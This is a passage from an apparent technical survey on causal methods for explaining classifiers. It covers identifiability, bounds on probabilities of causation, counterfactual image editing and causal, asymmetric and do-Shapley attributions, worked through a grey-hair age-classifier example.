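A causal quantity is identifiable if all SCMs with the same causal graph and the same observed distribution give it the same value. As Bareinboim and colleagues show, every interventional effect is identifiable when there are no unmeasured confounders:

P(all variables | do(X = x)) = the product of P(V | direct causes of V) over every variable V except X, with X = x

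This works because the observations already show how often each variable whose rule the intervention leaves in place takes each value, given its direct causes. In the example, age is the only cause of grey hair, so if everyone were young, 20% would have grey hair, the same share as among young people in the photographs. This gives the average score of 0.22 found earlier.

An unmeasured confounder can make an effect impossible to determine from observed data. Bareinboim and colleagues give two models in which X affects Y and a hidden variable affects both. The models have identical observed distributions, and Y occurs in 25% of the cases with X = 1. But setting X to 1 for everyone makes Y occur in 62.5% of cases in one model and 25% in the other. Some effects remain identifiable despite hidden confounders. Researchers find them with Pearl's do-calculus, a set of rules for rewriting expressions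 about interventions as expressions about observations.

### Deriving the range for one person

The question about one person depends on how the same person's hair would look at two ages, and no photograph shows both. Since age and grey hair are yes-or-no concepts here, the noise term for hair can do no more than sort people into four types. Let q be the share of people whose hair would be grey at either age:

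| Type | Grey if old | Grey if young | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always grey | yes | yes | q |
| Grey only when old | yes | no | 0.8 − q |
| Grey only when young | no | yes | 0.2 − q |
| Never grey | no | no | q |

The first two shares must add up to 0.8, because 80% of old people have grey hair. The first and third must add up to 0.2, the figure for young people. The fourth is whatever remains. No share can be negative, so q lies between 0 and 0.2.

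An old person with grey hair belongs to one of the first two types. The probability that their hair would have been grey in youth is therefore q/0.8, which is between 0 and 0.25. The expected score is 0.1 + 0.6 × this probability, so it is between 0.10 and 0.25.

Drawing a new hair colour, as Parafita and Vitrià did in 2019, gives a probability of 0.20 and a score of 0.22. This amounts to assuming that a person's hair colours at the two ages are unrelated (q = 0.16). More photographs or experiments could not narrow the range, because every q from 0 to 0.2 would fit them equally well.

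Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give general formulas for such ranges. One of their quantities is the probability of necessity, the probability that an effect would not have occurred without its cause, given that both did occur. Write p₁ for the effect's probability with the cause and p₀ for its probability without it. If there is no confounding and p₁ is at least p₀, then

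(p₁ − p₀)/p₁ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)/p₁

With p₁ = 0.8 and p₀ = 0.2, the probability that old age was necessary for the grey hair is between 0.75 and 1. This is equivalent to the earlier result that the hair would have been grey anyway with a probability between 0 and 0.25. The lower limit equals 1 − p₀/p₁, so it exceeds one half whenever an exposure more than doubles the risk of a disease. Courts have often used this threshold to decide legal responsibility.

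Tian and Pearl show that only stronger assumptions can narrow these bounds. One such assumption is monotonicity, which here means that nobody would have grey hair when young but not when old. Nobody then belongs to the third type, so q is 0.2 and the expected score is exactly 0.25. Monotonicity is plausible for grey hair but less so for make-up, which some people wear only when young and others only when old. Without confounding, a higher rate of grey hair among the young would rule out monotonicity, but no data could confirm it.

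Measuring more variables can also narrow the range. Suppose half of all people carry a gene that is unrelated to age. Among carriers, 100% have grey hair when old and 40% when young. Among non-carriers, the figures are 60% and 0%, so the overall figures are still 80% and 20%. The probability that an old, grey-haired carrier would have had grey hair if young is exactly 0.4, because all old carriers have grey hair. For a non-carrier, it is 0. The carriers' 0.4 lies outside the original range because that range describes the average over all old people with grey hair. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) develops ways to tighten Tian and Pearl's bounds when researchers know only part of the causal graph.

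### The causal hierarchy theorem

The hair example is typical. The causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues states that almost every SCM has

- another SCM that produces the same observations but gives different answers about interventions, and
- another that agrees with it on all observations and interventions but gives different answers about counterfactuals.

"Almost every" means that an SCM drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves a related theorem with a different definition of a negligible set.

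In one of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples, half of the patients take a drug, and half of each group survive. A randomized trial finds that the drug makes no difference to the survival rate. These facts fit a model in which the drug does nothing, but also one in which it saves half of the patients and kills the other half. A patient who took the drug and died would certainly have died without it under the first model, but would certainly have survived under the second.

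There are exceptions, such as a model in which Y copies X. An image classifier without random elements is similar, so experiments on pixels or hidden components determine its output for a particular changed image. Doubt arises when the change is to a concept, because someone must first work out what else about the person in the image would have been different.

In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) studied neural causal models, which are SCMs whose rules are neural networks. They proved that for any SCM over variables with finitely many values, some neural causal model matches all its observational, interventional and counterfactual distributions. But training on observations may not find that model, since many others fit the observations equally well. The hierarchy theorem still applies however powerful the model is, so a perfect fit to the observations is almost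 never enough to determine the effects of interventions.

Xia and colleagues build the causal graph into the model. They also provide an algorithm for deciding whether the graph and the observations determine a given effect and, if so, estimating it.

### Why images are harder

Pan and Bareinboim (2024) proved in *Counterfactual Image Editing* that the distribution of counterfactual images is not identifiable from labelled images and even a correct causal graph.

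In one example, 40% of old people and 20% of young people have grey hair, and the question is whether a young man without grey hair would have it if he were old. Two models with the same graph and data give probabilities of 0.4 and 0.25. Dividing people into four types, according to whether they would have grey hair if young and if old, shows that any probability from 0.25 to 0.50 is possible.

The other reason concerns features that nobody has labelled. Suppose half the people in each age group smile. Ageing might leave a person's smile unchanged, or it might make every smiling person serious and every serious person smile. Both rules fit the same photographs, so the data cannot show whether an aged portrait should keep its smile. The second rule is absurd, but we know that only from background knowledge.

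Pan and Bareinboim therefore set a weaker requirement. The user lists the features that matter, and the generator must fit the observed data and keep the counterfactual probabilities of those features within the best possible bounds. These conditions exclude answers that contradict the data and the graph, but they do not determine which of the remaining answers is correct. Features left off the list may change in any way.

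Continuous concepts raise the same difficulty. In the earlier example of cubes and balls, a Deep Causal Graph turned a large cube into a ball of size 1.15, 0.05 above the mean for balls. A model that subtracts the noise for balls instead of adding it gives 1.05 and, because the noise is symmetric, fits the data just as well. Getting 1.15 depends on assuming that objects keep their size rank when their shape changes.

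Rank is enough to determine the counterfactual for a single number, but an image has many independent sources of variation. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (2023) includes an impossibility result for general models with noise in several dimensions, and offers a method for bounding the resulting errors. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) uses continuous-time flow models to obtain identifiable image counterfactuals. Pan and Bareinboim's theorem implies that any such result must restrict how noise can produce an image.

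*High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) tests generators for properties that hold in every causal model. For example, an edit that changes nothing should return the original image. These tests can expose a faulty generator, but they cannot show which of two valid causal models is correct. Both rules for turning a cube into a ball would pass, since each returns the original cube when the shape stays the same or when someone reverses the change.

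### Probability of sufficiency: Bjøru et al.

*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) reports such ranges alongside its explanations. The framework combines an SCM of the concepts, a generator that turns concept values and the remaining details of a photograph into an image, and the classifier. Its attribution is the probability of sufficiency, which is the probability that setting a concept to a new value would change the predicted label to a given alternative.

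For one image, they set the concept and consider every combination d of values that its descendants could take:

probability of sufficiency = Σ P(d after the intervention | observed concepts) × [1 if the classifier gives the new label, otherwise 0]

If the cut-off for "old" is a score of 0.5, the old person with grey hair would get the label "young" only if their hair would not have been grey in youth. Being young therefore has a probability of sufficiency between 0.75 and 1.

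Bjøru and colleagues tested the framework on CelebA with two classifiers, one that labels people as young or old and one that labels them as attractive or not. They calculated each probability in three ways. The first uses a fully specified SCM, which has an exact rule for every concept and gives a single number. The second gives bounds that cover every SCM that fits the data and the graph. The third treats the concepts as independent, so changing one leaves the others as they were.

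| Intervention | Full SCM | Bounds | Independent concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make one woman old (label changes to "old") | 0.121 | 0.121–0.138 | 0.0 |
| Make young people old (label changes to "old") | 0.972 | 0.970–0.973 | 0.966 |
| Add make-up to young women (label changes to "attractive") | 0.410 | 0.401–0.442 | 0.353 |

Each row covers only people who did not already have the new label, and the last row only women without make-up.

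The woman in the first row is an unusual case. When the generator made her look old but gave her neither grey hair nor glasses, the classifier still labelled her "young". Adding either one changed the label to "old". Her probability of sufficiency is therefore the probability that she would have had grey hair or glasses if she had been old. If the concepts are independent, making her old gives her neither, so the result is zero. The full SCM gives 0.121, near one end of the range, and drawing new values for hair and glasses gives 0.137, near the other end.

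The full SCM gives the lowest possible value because Bjøru and colleagues assume monotonicity, which here means excluding any rule by which a person would have grey hair when young but not when old. In Tian and Pearl's formulas, monotonicity always gives the lower bound on the probability of sufficiency.

Make-up has a larger effect when the concepts are linked because, in the causal graph, it also makes a pointy nose and arched eyebrows more likely. Giving a pointy nose to young women who lacked one changed the label from "not attractive" to "attractive" in 35% of cases.

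The calculation with independent concepts measures only the direct effect. Bjøru and colleagues prefer the total effect because the direct effect depends on which concepts the researcher lists. If age is the only concept, its direct effect includes its influence through grey hair, glasses and wrinkles. If the list also contains every visible sign of age, age has no direct effect. This is a good reason to report the list of concepts with any direct effect.

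Bjøru and colleagues also compared their scores with TCAV. TCAV gave arched eyebrows a score of 0.995 for women labelled "not attractive", but adding arched eyebrows changed the label of only 3.4% of the young women. They suggest that correlated concepts influence TCAV, as happened with the red and green bars. However, TCAV also counts increases in the classifier's output that are too small to change a label, so the two figures do not necessarily conflict.

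### When the bounds are wide

The bounds in the table are narrow largely because the photographs contain few young people with grey hair. Under the hair rule that Bjøru and colleagues publish, about 0.1% of young women and 7.5% of old women have grey hair. The probability that a young woman without grey hair would have it in old age must then be between about 0.074 and 0.075, however people divide into the four types.

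For one of the rare young women with grey hair, the range is 0 to 1. All of them might keep it in old age, or none might, because old women of other types could make up the whole 7.5%. The full SCM implies that all of them would keep it. Bjøru and colleagues warn that in such rare cases, two models that fit the data can give opposite explanations, each with apparent certainty. These cases may also most need explaining, since a classifier has had little training on them.

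### What the bounds leave out

The bounds cover uncertainty about the rules for each concept, but not about the causal graph, which is assumed to be correct. Changing the graph can affect the result much more than changing the rules. In the make-up example, removing the links between concepts lowers the result from 0.410 to 0.353, well below the lower bound of 0.401.

The causal graph is open to question. Bjøru and colleagues used software to find dependent pairs of concepts and a language model to help choose the direction of each arrow. Their graph includes an arrow from gender to smiling. They defend it as a summary of social influences but acknowledge that it might instead reflect how the photographs were selected. They also required age and gender to be independent because they consider the correlation between them in CelebA spurious.

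The bounds also don't cover errors in the generator. The value of 0.121 depends on one generated image, the old woman with neither grey hair nor glasses. If a better generator had aged her face more convincingly and the classifier had labelled it "old", the probability of sufficiency would have been 1. Bjøru and colleagues checked the generator only by looking at its images. They point out that it also shifts ages that should stay the same, because it represents age only as "young" or "old". A person close to the boundary may look younger in the generated image, and the explanation would then attribute the change in the label to some other concept.

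Small samples add further uncertainty. Adding grey hair changed the label from "young" to "old" for 58% of men and 18% of women, a difference worth investigating. The 40% figure for women with glasses comes from only 15 photographs.

### Assumptions by family of method

The main families of methods differ in how much they assume. Shapley values appear separately because they can divide credit among filters, pixels or concepts.

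| Assumption | Filters | Pixels | Concepts | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known causal graph | The architecture provides it | Needed only if some inputs cause others | Needed | Needed if the features affect one another |
| Causal sufficiency | Needed for a surrogate, but not for experiments on the network | Not needed when setting pixels directly | Needed, unless the model includes hidden confounders | Needed to estimate effects from data, with the same exception |
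| Every combination possible | Ablation can create unnatural activations | Masking can create unnatural images | Needed to fit the SCM and the generator | Needed for many groups of features |
| Separately changeable concepts | Not needed, as each filter can change alone | Not needed, as each pixel can change alone | Needed | Needed when the features are concepts |
| Faithful generator | Not needed | Not needed for masking | Needed for images | Needed for concepts in images |

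Most of these assumptions allow only partial tests:

| Assumption | Can researchers test it? | Error if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Known causal graph | Partly: data can contradict a graph but rarely single out one | A change spreads to the wrong concepts, or fails to spread |
| Causal sufficiency | Only by comparing observations with an experiment | A correlation passes for an effect, or hides one |
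| Every combination possible | Partly: they can count the combinations in the data | The result depends on extrapolation |
| Separately changeable concepts | Partly: they can check definitions and try the edits | The intervention has no clear meaning, or changes two concepts |
| Faithful generator | Partly: they can check the edits, or use data with known answers | The explanation credits one concept with the effect of another |

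A graph is testable when it implies that some variables are independent. For instance, if X affects Z and Z affects Y, then X and Y should be unrelated among cases with the same Z. But the reversed chain, from Y to Z to X, implies the same thing. In Bareinboim and colleagues' example, the two chains produce identical data. If each link passes on its value correctly 90% of the time, setting X to 1 makes Y equal to 1 with probability 0.82 in the first chain and 0.5 in the second. When two concepts are correlated, such as age and grey hair, observations cannot determine which one affects the other without further assumptions about the rules that generate them.

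Causal sufficiency is hard to test for concepts because nobody can assign people an age at random. *Causal Inference with Deep Causal Graphs* (Parafita and Vitrià, 2020) allows for hidden confounders, but the researcher still has to decide which concepts they affect. Its model also assumes that every combination of concepts has a nonzero probability. A very unlikely combination may still be absent from the training data, and the model's answer then depends on how its networks extrapolate.

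### When a model's response reveals a cause in the world

A correct explanation of a classifier may still say nothing about what causes the true label. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, examine when it does. They measure how much a model's prediction changes, on average, when one feature goes from 0 to 1 and the other features keep their values. They prove that this average is non-zero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the real outcome, provided that

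1. no relevant variable is missing from the data,
2. no feature is an effect of the outcome,
3. the data have no independences beyond those the causal graph implies (for example, because two effects happen to cancel out), and
4. the model has learned the outcome's exact probability for every combination of features.

Their example of a misleading response is a model that predicts more drownings when ice cream sales rise. If hot weather causes both and the model has no data on temperature, the first condition fails. If temperature is included as a feature, a model that met all four conditions would ignore ice cream sales. A real model might still give them some weight, because sales and temperature are so closely correlated that it would lose little accuracy by using either one.

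Missing causes can produce subtler errors. Suppose an unmeasured infection raises both patients' temperature readings and their risk of death, so that the reading is a useful proxy for the infection. A hot room also raises the reading but has no effect on survival. Among patients with the same high reading, those in hot rooms are less likely to be infected, so an accurate model predicts a lower risk for them, and the hot room appears to protect patients. Cheng and colleagues show that a simple check exposes this kind of error, because room temperature on its own is unrelated to death. The check does not catch every false cause. If an unmeasured cause has neither a measured cause nor a measured effect, they consider a causal interpretation impossible.

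The second condition excludes many image classifiers, because they rely on effects of what they predict, such as grey hair or a shadow on an X-ray.

Cheng and colleagues take the outcome in image classification to be the label that someone assigned, rather than the fact it describes. If annotators judged age from photographs, grey hair may well have caused them to choose "old", and the classifier's response to grey hair could reveal how they made their decisions. Cheng and colleagues also suggest distrusting a classifier that appears to rely mainly on the background. This is sensible, but it reverses the direction of inference, because the auditor uses existing knowledge that the background should not determine the label to find a fault in the model.

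## Dividing credit among features that cause one another

For the face classifier, making people old instead of young raises the average "old" score by 0.56, and giving them grey hair raises it by 0.60. These effects add up to 1.16, although the highest and lowest possible scores are only 0.80 apart. The sum is too large because it counts the effect of age through hair colour (0.36) twice. Dividing a score among several features therefore requires a rule for sharing the effects that one feature has through another.

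The most popular rule is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members. To explain a prediction, we treat the features as the members, and the difference between the prediction and the average prediction as the earnings. We reveal the features one at a time and record how much each one changes the expected score. The change depends on which features came earlier, so we average it over every possible order:

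φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ is the credit for feature i, and the sum runs over all n! orders of the n features. S is the set of features revealed before i. The value function v(S) is the expected score when we know only the features in S. Since many orders share the same S, we can instead sum over sets, or "coalitions", and give each one the weight |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!.

The credits add up to the difference being explained, as they do in Integrated Gradients. A feature that never changes v gets no credit, and two features that always change v equally get equal credit. If v is the sum of two other value functions, each feature's credit is the sum of its credits under those two. No other rule has all four properties. But the properties only relate the credits to v, and a classifier can't compute a score from only some of its features, so v depends on how the analyst chooses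 to fill in the missing ones.

### Three ways to fill in a missing feature

An old person with grey hair scores 0.9 and the average score is 0.5, so there is 0.4 to divide between age and hair.

- **Marginal** values draw the missing feature from its overall distribution, regardless of what we know. Half of all people have grey hair, so knowing only that the person is old gives 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.60. Half of all people are old, so knowing only the grey hair gives 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.80.
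- **Conditional** values draw it from people who share the known feature. Of old people, 80% have grey hair, which gives 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.78. Of grey-haired people, 80% are old, which gives 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.86.
- **Causal** values set the known feature by an intervention. Making someone old gives them grey hair with probability 0.8, so the score is again 0.78. Dyeing someone's hair grey does not change their age, so the score is 0.80.

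| Method | Nothing known | Age known | Hair known | Both known | Credit for age | Credit for grey hair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Conditional | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Causal | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

In the last row, revealing age first credits 0.28 to age and 0.12 to hair. Revealing hair first credits 0.30 to hair and 0.10 to age. The averages are 0.19 for age and 0.21 for hair.

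The marginal split describes how the classifier uses each feature. In a weighted sum like this one, each feature's credit is its weight times its distance from the average, such as 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.30. The conditional split describes how much knowing each feature improves a guess at the score. It gives age some credit because old people tend to have grey hair, and it gives hair some credit because grey-haired people tend to be old. The causal split keeps the credit age gets from hair but drops the credit hair gets from age, because age can turn hair grey but grey hair can't make anyone older.

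### Dropping an input as an intervention

Shapley values became popular in machine learning largely through SHAP, a method and software package that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. Their theory calls for conditional values, which are hard to compute, so the software approximates them with marginal values by treating the features as independent. Other researchers then tried to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional values.

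Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation, rather than the theory, was right. They treat dropping an input as an intervention on the algorithm, not on the object that the input describes. Setting one input to the algorithm doesn't change the others, so the missing inputs should keep their usual joint distribution. The marginal value function therefore equals E[output | do(known inputs)], whatever the causal relations in the outside world.

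Their example is an algorithm that returns its first input and ignores its second. Each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two are always the same. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above average. Conditional values give 0.25 of this to each input, because seeing either one reveals the output. Marginal values give the ignored input nothing.

They also ran tests on linear models. In one, they repeatedly picked four measurements from a smartphone dataset on human activity and fitted a linear model that predicted one from the other three. They then compared both kinds of Shapley value with each input's weight times its distance from its average. The marginal values were much closer to this product. But for a linear model the product is the marginal value by definition, so the experiment shows how far conditional values can depart from it, not which kind of value explains the model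 better.

Marginal filling, however, can create impossible cases. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) describes a model that uses age and possession of a driving licence. Drawing the two separately produces licensed drivers under 16, for whom the model extrapolates beyond its training data. Rozenfeld considers this a practical problem that engineers can at least partly remedy. It is more serious for photographs, because redrawing pixels separately almost always produces an image unlike the training data.

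### Counting effects that pass through other features

In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) object that marginal values leave out indirect effects. A genetic marker that affects a prediction only by way of other features would get no credit, although people usually give a root cause a good deal. They therefore define v with interventions on the features in the world:

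v(S) = E[f(X) | do(features in S = their observed values)]

They also split each feature's credit into a direct part, calculated with the distribution of the missing features held fixed, and an indirect part, which comes from the change in that distribution. If we reveal the old person's age first, the score rises from 0.50 to 0.60 directly and from 0.60 to 0.78 through hair colour. If we reveal the hair first, age adds 0.10 directly and nothing indirectly. Averaged over the two orders, age gets 0.10 of direct credit and 0.09 of indirect credit, for a total of 0.19.

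Heskes and colleagues tested this on a model that predicts bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from the date and the weather. The temperature was about 13°C on both October 10 and December 3, 2012, which is cool for October but warm for December. The model predicted about 6,100 and 6,200 rentals for the two days. Their marginal values were similar, with most of the credit going to temperature. Their causal values divided the credit between season and temperature, and differed between the two days.

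The face classifier behaves similarly. Brown hair has a marginal value of −0.30 for young and old people alike. Its causal value is −0.21 for a young person but −0.39 for an old one, because we expect an old person to have grey hair.

Whether this is an improvement depends on what the explanation is for. Heskes and colleagues appeal to psychological theories that people explain an event by comparing it with what is normal, but they had not yet tested their explanations on users. An engineer who wants to know how the classifier treats brown hair may prefer the constant −0.30.

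### Revealing causes before their effects

Frye, Rowat and Feige proposed asymmetric Shapley values, another way to include causal knowledge. These use only orders in which causes come before effects, and fill in missing features by conditioning. In the face example, age must come first, so it gets 0.28 and grey hair gets 0.12.

Heskes and colleagues compare the methods on a model with two correlated features that uses only one of them. The unused feature can still help to predict the output through its link with the other. The table shows how much of this predictable change each method credits to the unused feature:

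| The unused feature | Marginal | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric conditional | Asymmetric causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes the used one | None | Half | Half | All | All |
| Is an effect of the used one | None | Half | None | None | None |
| Shares a hidden cause with it | None | Half | None | Half | None |
| Affects it and is affected by it | None | Half | Half | Half | Half |

Neither the marginal nor the conditional values change from row to row, so neither can reflect the direction of causation. The asymmetric conditional method gives credit to a feature that only shares a hidden cause with the feature the model uses, which Heskes and colleagues consider a mistake. They see a case for asymmetric causal values when events follow one another in time, because people tend to blame the root cause.

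A drawback of restricting the orders is that an arrow with no effect can change how credit is divided. Suppose a network outputs 1 when exactly one of two unrelated switches is on, and 0 otherwise. When the output is 1, each switch gets a credit of 0.25. Now add an arrow of zero strength from the first switch to the second. The first switch must then come first in the order. Knowing its state alone doesn't help predict the output, so its credit drops to 0 and the second switch gets 0.50.

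Shapley flow, by Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, assigns credit to the arrows of the causal graph instead of to the features. In the face classifier, the arrows from age to hair, from age to the score and from hair to the score would each get separate credit. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) raises a different objection, that causal Shapley values do not separate what a feature adds from what it inherits from its causes. If everyone's hair turned grey exactly when they became old, hair colour would carry no information beyond age. Grey hair would still get a causal Shapley value of 0.15, compared with 0.25 for age, because dyeing someone's hair would change the score.

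### Are conditional values ever right?

Rozenfeld argues that conditional values treat correlation as causation. They fill in hair colour from age, as if age caused grey hair, and also fill in age from hair colour, as if grey hair caused ageing. With two features, each conditional value is the average of the values under these two assumptions. If age causes grey hair, revealing age first gives 0.28 for age and 0.12 for hair. If grey hair causes ageing, revealing hair first gives 0.04 for age and 0.36 for hair. The averages are 0.16 for age and 0.24 for hair, as in the conditional row of the first table.

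Rozenfeld calls the values being averaged "causal Shapley values", but they are the asymmetric kind. The symmetric kind, from Heskes and colleagues, would average 0.13 and 0.27. The criticism still holds after this correction, because conditional filling lets a feature affect its own causes.

Rozenfeld concludes from this that the conditional approach is fundamentally flawed and that marginal values are preferable. This conclusion holds if the values are meant to describe causes, but not if someone only wants to know which facts about a person best predict the classifier's score, because a feature that the classifier ignores can still be informative about that score. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* accordingly recommends choosing between conditional and marginal values by purpose.

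Janzing and Heskes also disagree less than they seem to, because they intervene on different things. If a classifier judged age only by hair colour, with the same weight of 0.6, age would get a marginal value of 0 and a causal value of 0.09 for the old, grey-haired person. An engineer needs the marginal value, which is 0 because no part of the classifier responds to wrinkles, while the causal value matters to someone asking whether being old affects the score. Bucur (2025), a co-author of the *Causal Shapley Values* paper, likewise recommends interventional values for explaining the process that generated the data.

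### do-Shapley values

In *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022) extend the idea from models to outcomes in the world. Their example is a video streaming company that wants to know how sales calls, discounts, bugs and other factors contribute to keeping its customers. Their do-Shapley values use the same formula as causal Shapley values, with any outcome Y in place of the model's output:

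v(S) = E[Y | do(features in S = their observed values)]

The two coincide if Y is the output of a model. Otherwise they can differ sharply, especially when a feature is an effect of the outcome. Grey hair gets 0.21 for the classifier's score but would get 0 for a person's true age, because changing hair colour does not change age. *cc-Shapley* (2026) describes a similar case, in which causal Shapley values give negative credit to a feature that helps a model predict the outcome but does not cause it. The paper calls this credit false, which is correct for the outcome, but the credit can still describe the model accurately.

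Jung and colleagues prove that only do-Shapley values meet four conditions. The credits add up to the whole effect, causally irrelevant features get zero, features with equal causal power get equal credit, and the credits of any group approximate that group's joint effect as closely as possible by weighted least squares.

An experimenter can rerun a model with different inputs but can't do the same with a company's customers, so v must usually be estimated from observations. Jung and colleagues proved that this is possible if no feature is linked to one of its direct effects by a chain of hidden common causes. They developed three estimators for common special cases and tested them on artificial data with three features. The best estimator combines two fitted models and remains accurate if either is correct. In one comparison, the outcome was 3V₁ + 0.4V₂ + V₃ plus noise. The rank correlation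 between the estimated and true importance of the features was 1.0, 0.8 and 0.93 for three causal graphs. For conditional Shapley values, it was −0.28, −0.74 and 0.52 for the same graphs, so in two of them the conditional ranking was closer to the reverse of the true ranking than to the true ranking itself.

### One causal model for every coalition

With K features, there are 2^K coalitions, and each may need its own "estimand", a formula that expresses the effect of an intervention in terms of observed data. Parafita and colleagues illustrate this with a graph in which age affects education and seniority, education affects seniority, and education and seniority affect salary. The estimand for education alone is

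E[salary | do(education = e)] = the average over ages a of E[salary | e, a]

To use the formula, a researcher fits a model that predicts salary from education and age, then averages its predictions over everyone's age. Another coalition may need different formulas and models, and the number of coalitions grows from 8 with three features to more than a million with 20. Software can derive the formulas, but turning each one into a reliable calculation takes manual work.

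Parafita and colleagues instead train one SCM, with the known graph, to match the observed data. To compute v(S), they set the features in S to their observed values, sample the remaining features in causal order, compute the outcome and average over many samples. The trained model's rules and noise terms may be very different from the real ones, but this does not affect an identifiable quantity, because the graph and the observed distribution determine its value. They call the approach "estimand-agnostic" because it requires that a formula exist but does not use it.

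In the salary example, all the variables are yes-or-no. The probability of a high salary is 0.1 + 0.5 × education + 0.3 × seniority, and the average is about 0.39. An older employee with a degree and a senior position has a probability of 0.90. From the published rules, the difference of about 0.51 divides as follows:

| Feature | Marginal value | do-Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0 | 0.14 |
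| Education | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Seniority | 0.20 | 0.11 |

Age gets no marginal credit because salary does not depend on it directly. Its do-Shapley value is positive because, in this graph, older people are more likely to have a degree and a senior position.

The method can explain either a model or the process behind the data. To explain a model, the researchers replace the outcome in the graph with the model's output. When the method explains a real outcome, the features rarely account for all of it. If people rent 260 bicycles in an hour when the average for that weather is 200, the features can't explain the extra 60. Parafita and colleagues prove that this remainder is the do-Shapley value of the outcome's noise term, provided that the noise is added to the effect of the direct causes and no hidden confounder affects the outcome.

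### Skipping coalitions

Many coalitions have the same value. In the chain A → B → Y, A affects Y only through B. Once B is set, setting A makes no difference, so v({A, B}) = v({B}). Parafita and colleagues call B a "frontier" between A and Y.

Their Frontier-Reducibility Algorithm (FRA) uses this to shrink each coalition before computing its value. It goes through the members from last to first in causal order and removes a feature if later members block all its paths to the outcome. It then looks for the reduced coalition among earlier results and runs the SCM only if the coalition is new. In a chain of ten features, every coalition reduces to its last member or to the empty set, so FRA needs 11 calculations instead of 1,024.

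FRA saves less computation on most graphs. In random graphs with up to 20 features, the share of coalitions that still needed a calculation approached the probability of an arrow between two variables, so FRA removed about 90% of the work when that probability was 0.1. In timed tests with that probability set to 0.25, FRA was about ten times as fast as computing every coalition from scratch and twice as fast as only storing results for reuse.

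The advantage was much smaller with 100 features and 1,000 random orders. The calculation took 26 minutes without a store, just over 25 with an ordinary one and just over 21 with FRA. These tests used a simple linear SCM. Each skipped calculation would save more time with a slower SCM, and running FRA itself took only 8 seconds in total.

FRA cannot remove a direct cause of the outcome, so it reduces no coalitions if every feature is a direct cause. In the salary example, it reduces only one of the eight coalitions, by dropping age when education and seniority are both set. Parafita and colleagues do not claim to have overcome the exponential growth in the worst case.

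*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea by grouping all the coalitions that share a value, computing that value once and using a formula for the group's total weight. This gives exact results in time proportional to the number of groups, which ranges from roughly the number of features, K, to 2^K. When there are too many groups to compute, the method uses each calculation on a group it has not yet visited. On graphs learned from real tabular data, this reduced the error by several orders of magnitude as the number of calculations approached the number of groups.

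Witter and colleagues also simplified the check for identifiability. They proved that testing the effect of each feature on its own is enough, so 20 features need 20 tests, which researchers can run before training anything. Earlier, Parafita and colleagues had to test each coalition as it came up and stop with an error if one failed, possibly after hours of computation.

### How well the estimates work

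To measure accuracy, Parafita and colleagues invented a process with known rules, so they could compute the true do-Shapley values by intervening on it. They trained several kinds of SCM on samples from the process and repeated the experiment 30 times. The models that fitted the data best also gave the most accurate values. A linear SCM did worst, while Deep Causal Graphs and a model that represents the whole graph with one function did best. Models built from Distributional Causal Nodes, a design that Parafita and Vitrià proposed in 2019, came close, perhaps because the data were artificial. When the researchers hid one of the common causes, Deep Causal Graphs were the most accurate.

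All these models received the correct causal graph, so the experiment tests the estimation but not the most important assumption, that the graph is correct. Parafita and colleagues acknowledge that their method is sensitive to a wrong graph and that, unlike the best estimator of Jung and colleagues, it is not guaranteed to stay accurate when part of the model is wrong.

Their two studies of real data have no known correct answers. In one, they drew a graph for ten items from a 2015 US health survey and explained each person's probability of diabetes. High blood pressure, high cholesterol and body mass index (BMI) were the most important features. A BMI above 30 added as much as 20 percentage points to the probability, while a lower one subtracted as much as 10. Smoking got zero credit, but only because the graph was drawn with no path from smoking to diabetes, and a reader could easily mistake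 this assumption for a finding.

The other study explained hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The hour of the day mattered most, followed by the noise term and then temperature. The hours from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. raised rentals, while temperatures below 15°C or above 35°C, humidity above 80% and wind above 15 km/h lowered them. An explanation that divided each total among the measured features alone would hide the large share for noise. Parafita and colleagues based both graphs on common sense and present the results only as illustrations.

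### From tables to images

Heskes, Jung, Parafita, Witter and their colleagues tested their methods on tabular data or artificial variables, never on images. Shapley values for pixels are nevertheless common. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which a fixed baseline replaces the missing pixels. This is an intervention on the inputs, as Janzing and colleagues recommend, but it sets the missing pixels to one arbitrary value instead of averaging over their natural distribution. The result therefore depends on the baseline, much as ReX's results depend on the colour of its mask.

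ConceptSHAP divides credit among concepts. According to *LIBERTy* (2026), it measures how much each concept contributes to a model's predictive performance across a dataset, so it does not explain individual images. It also represents concepts as directions in the network's activations, not as variables in a causal graph.

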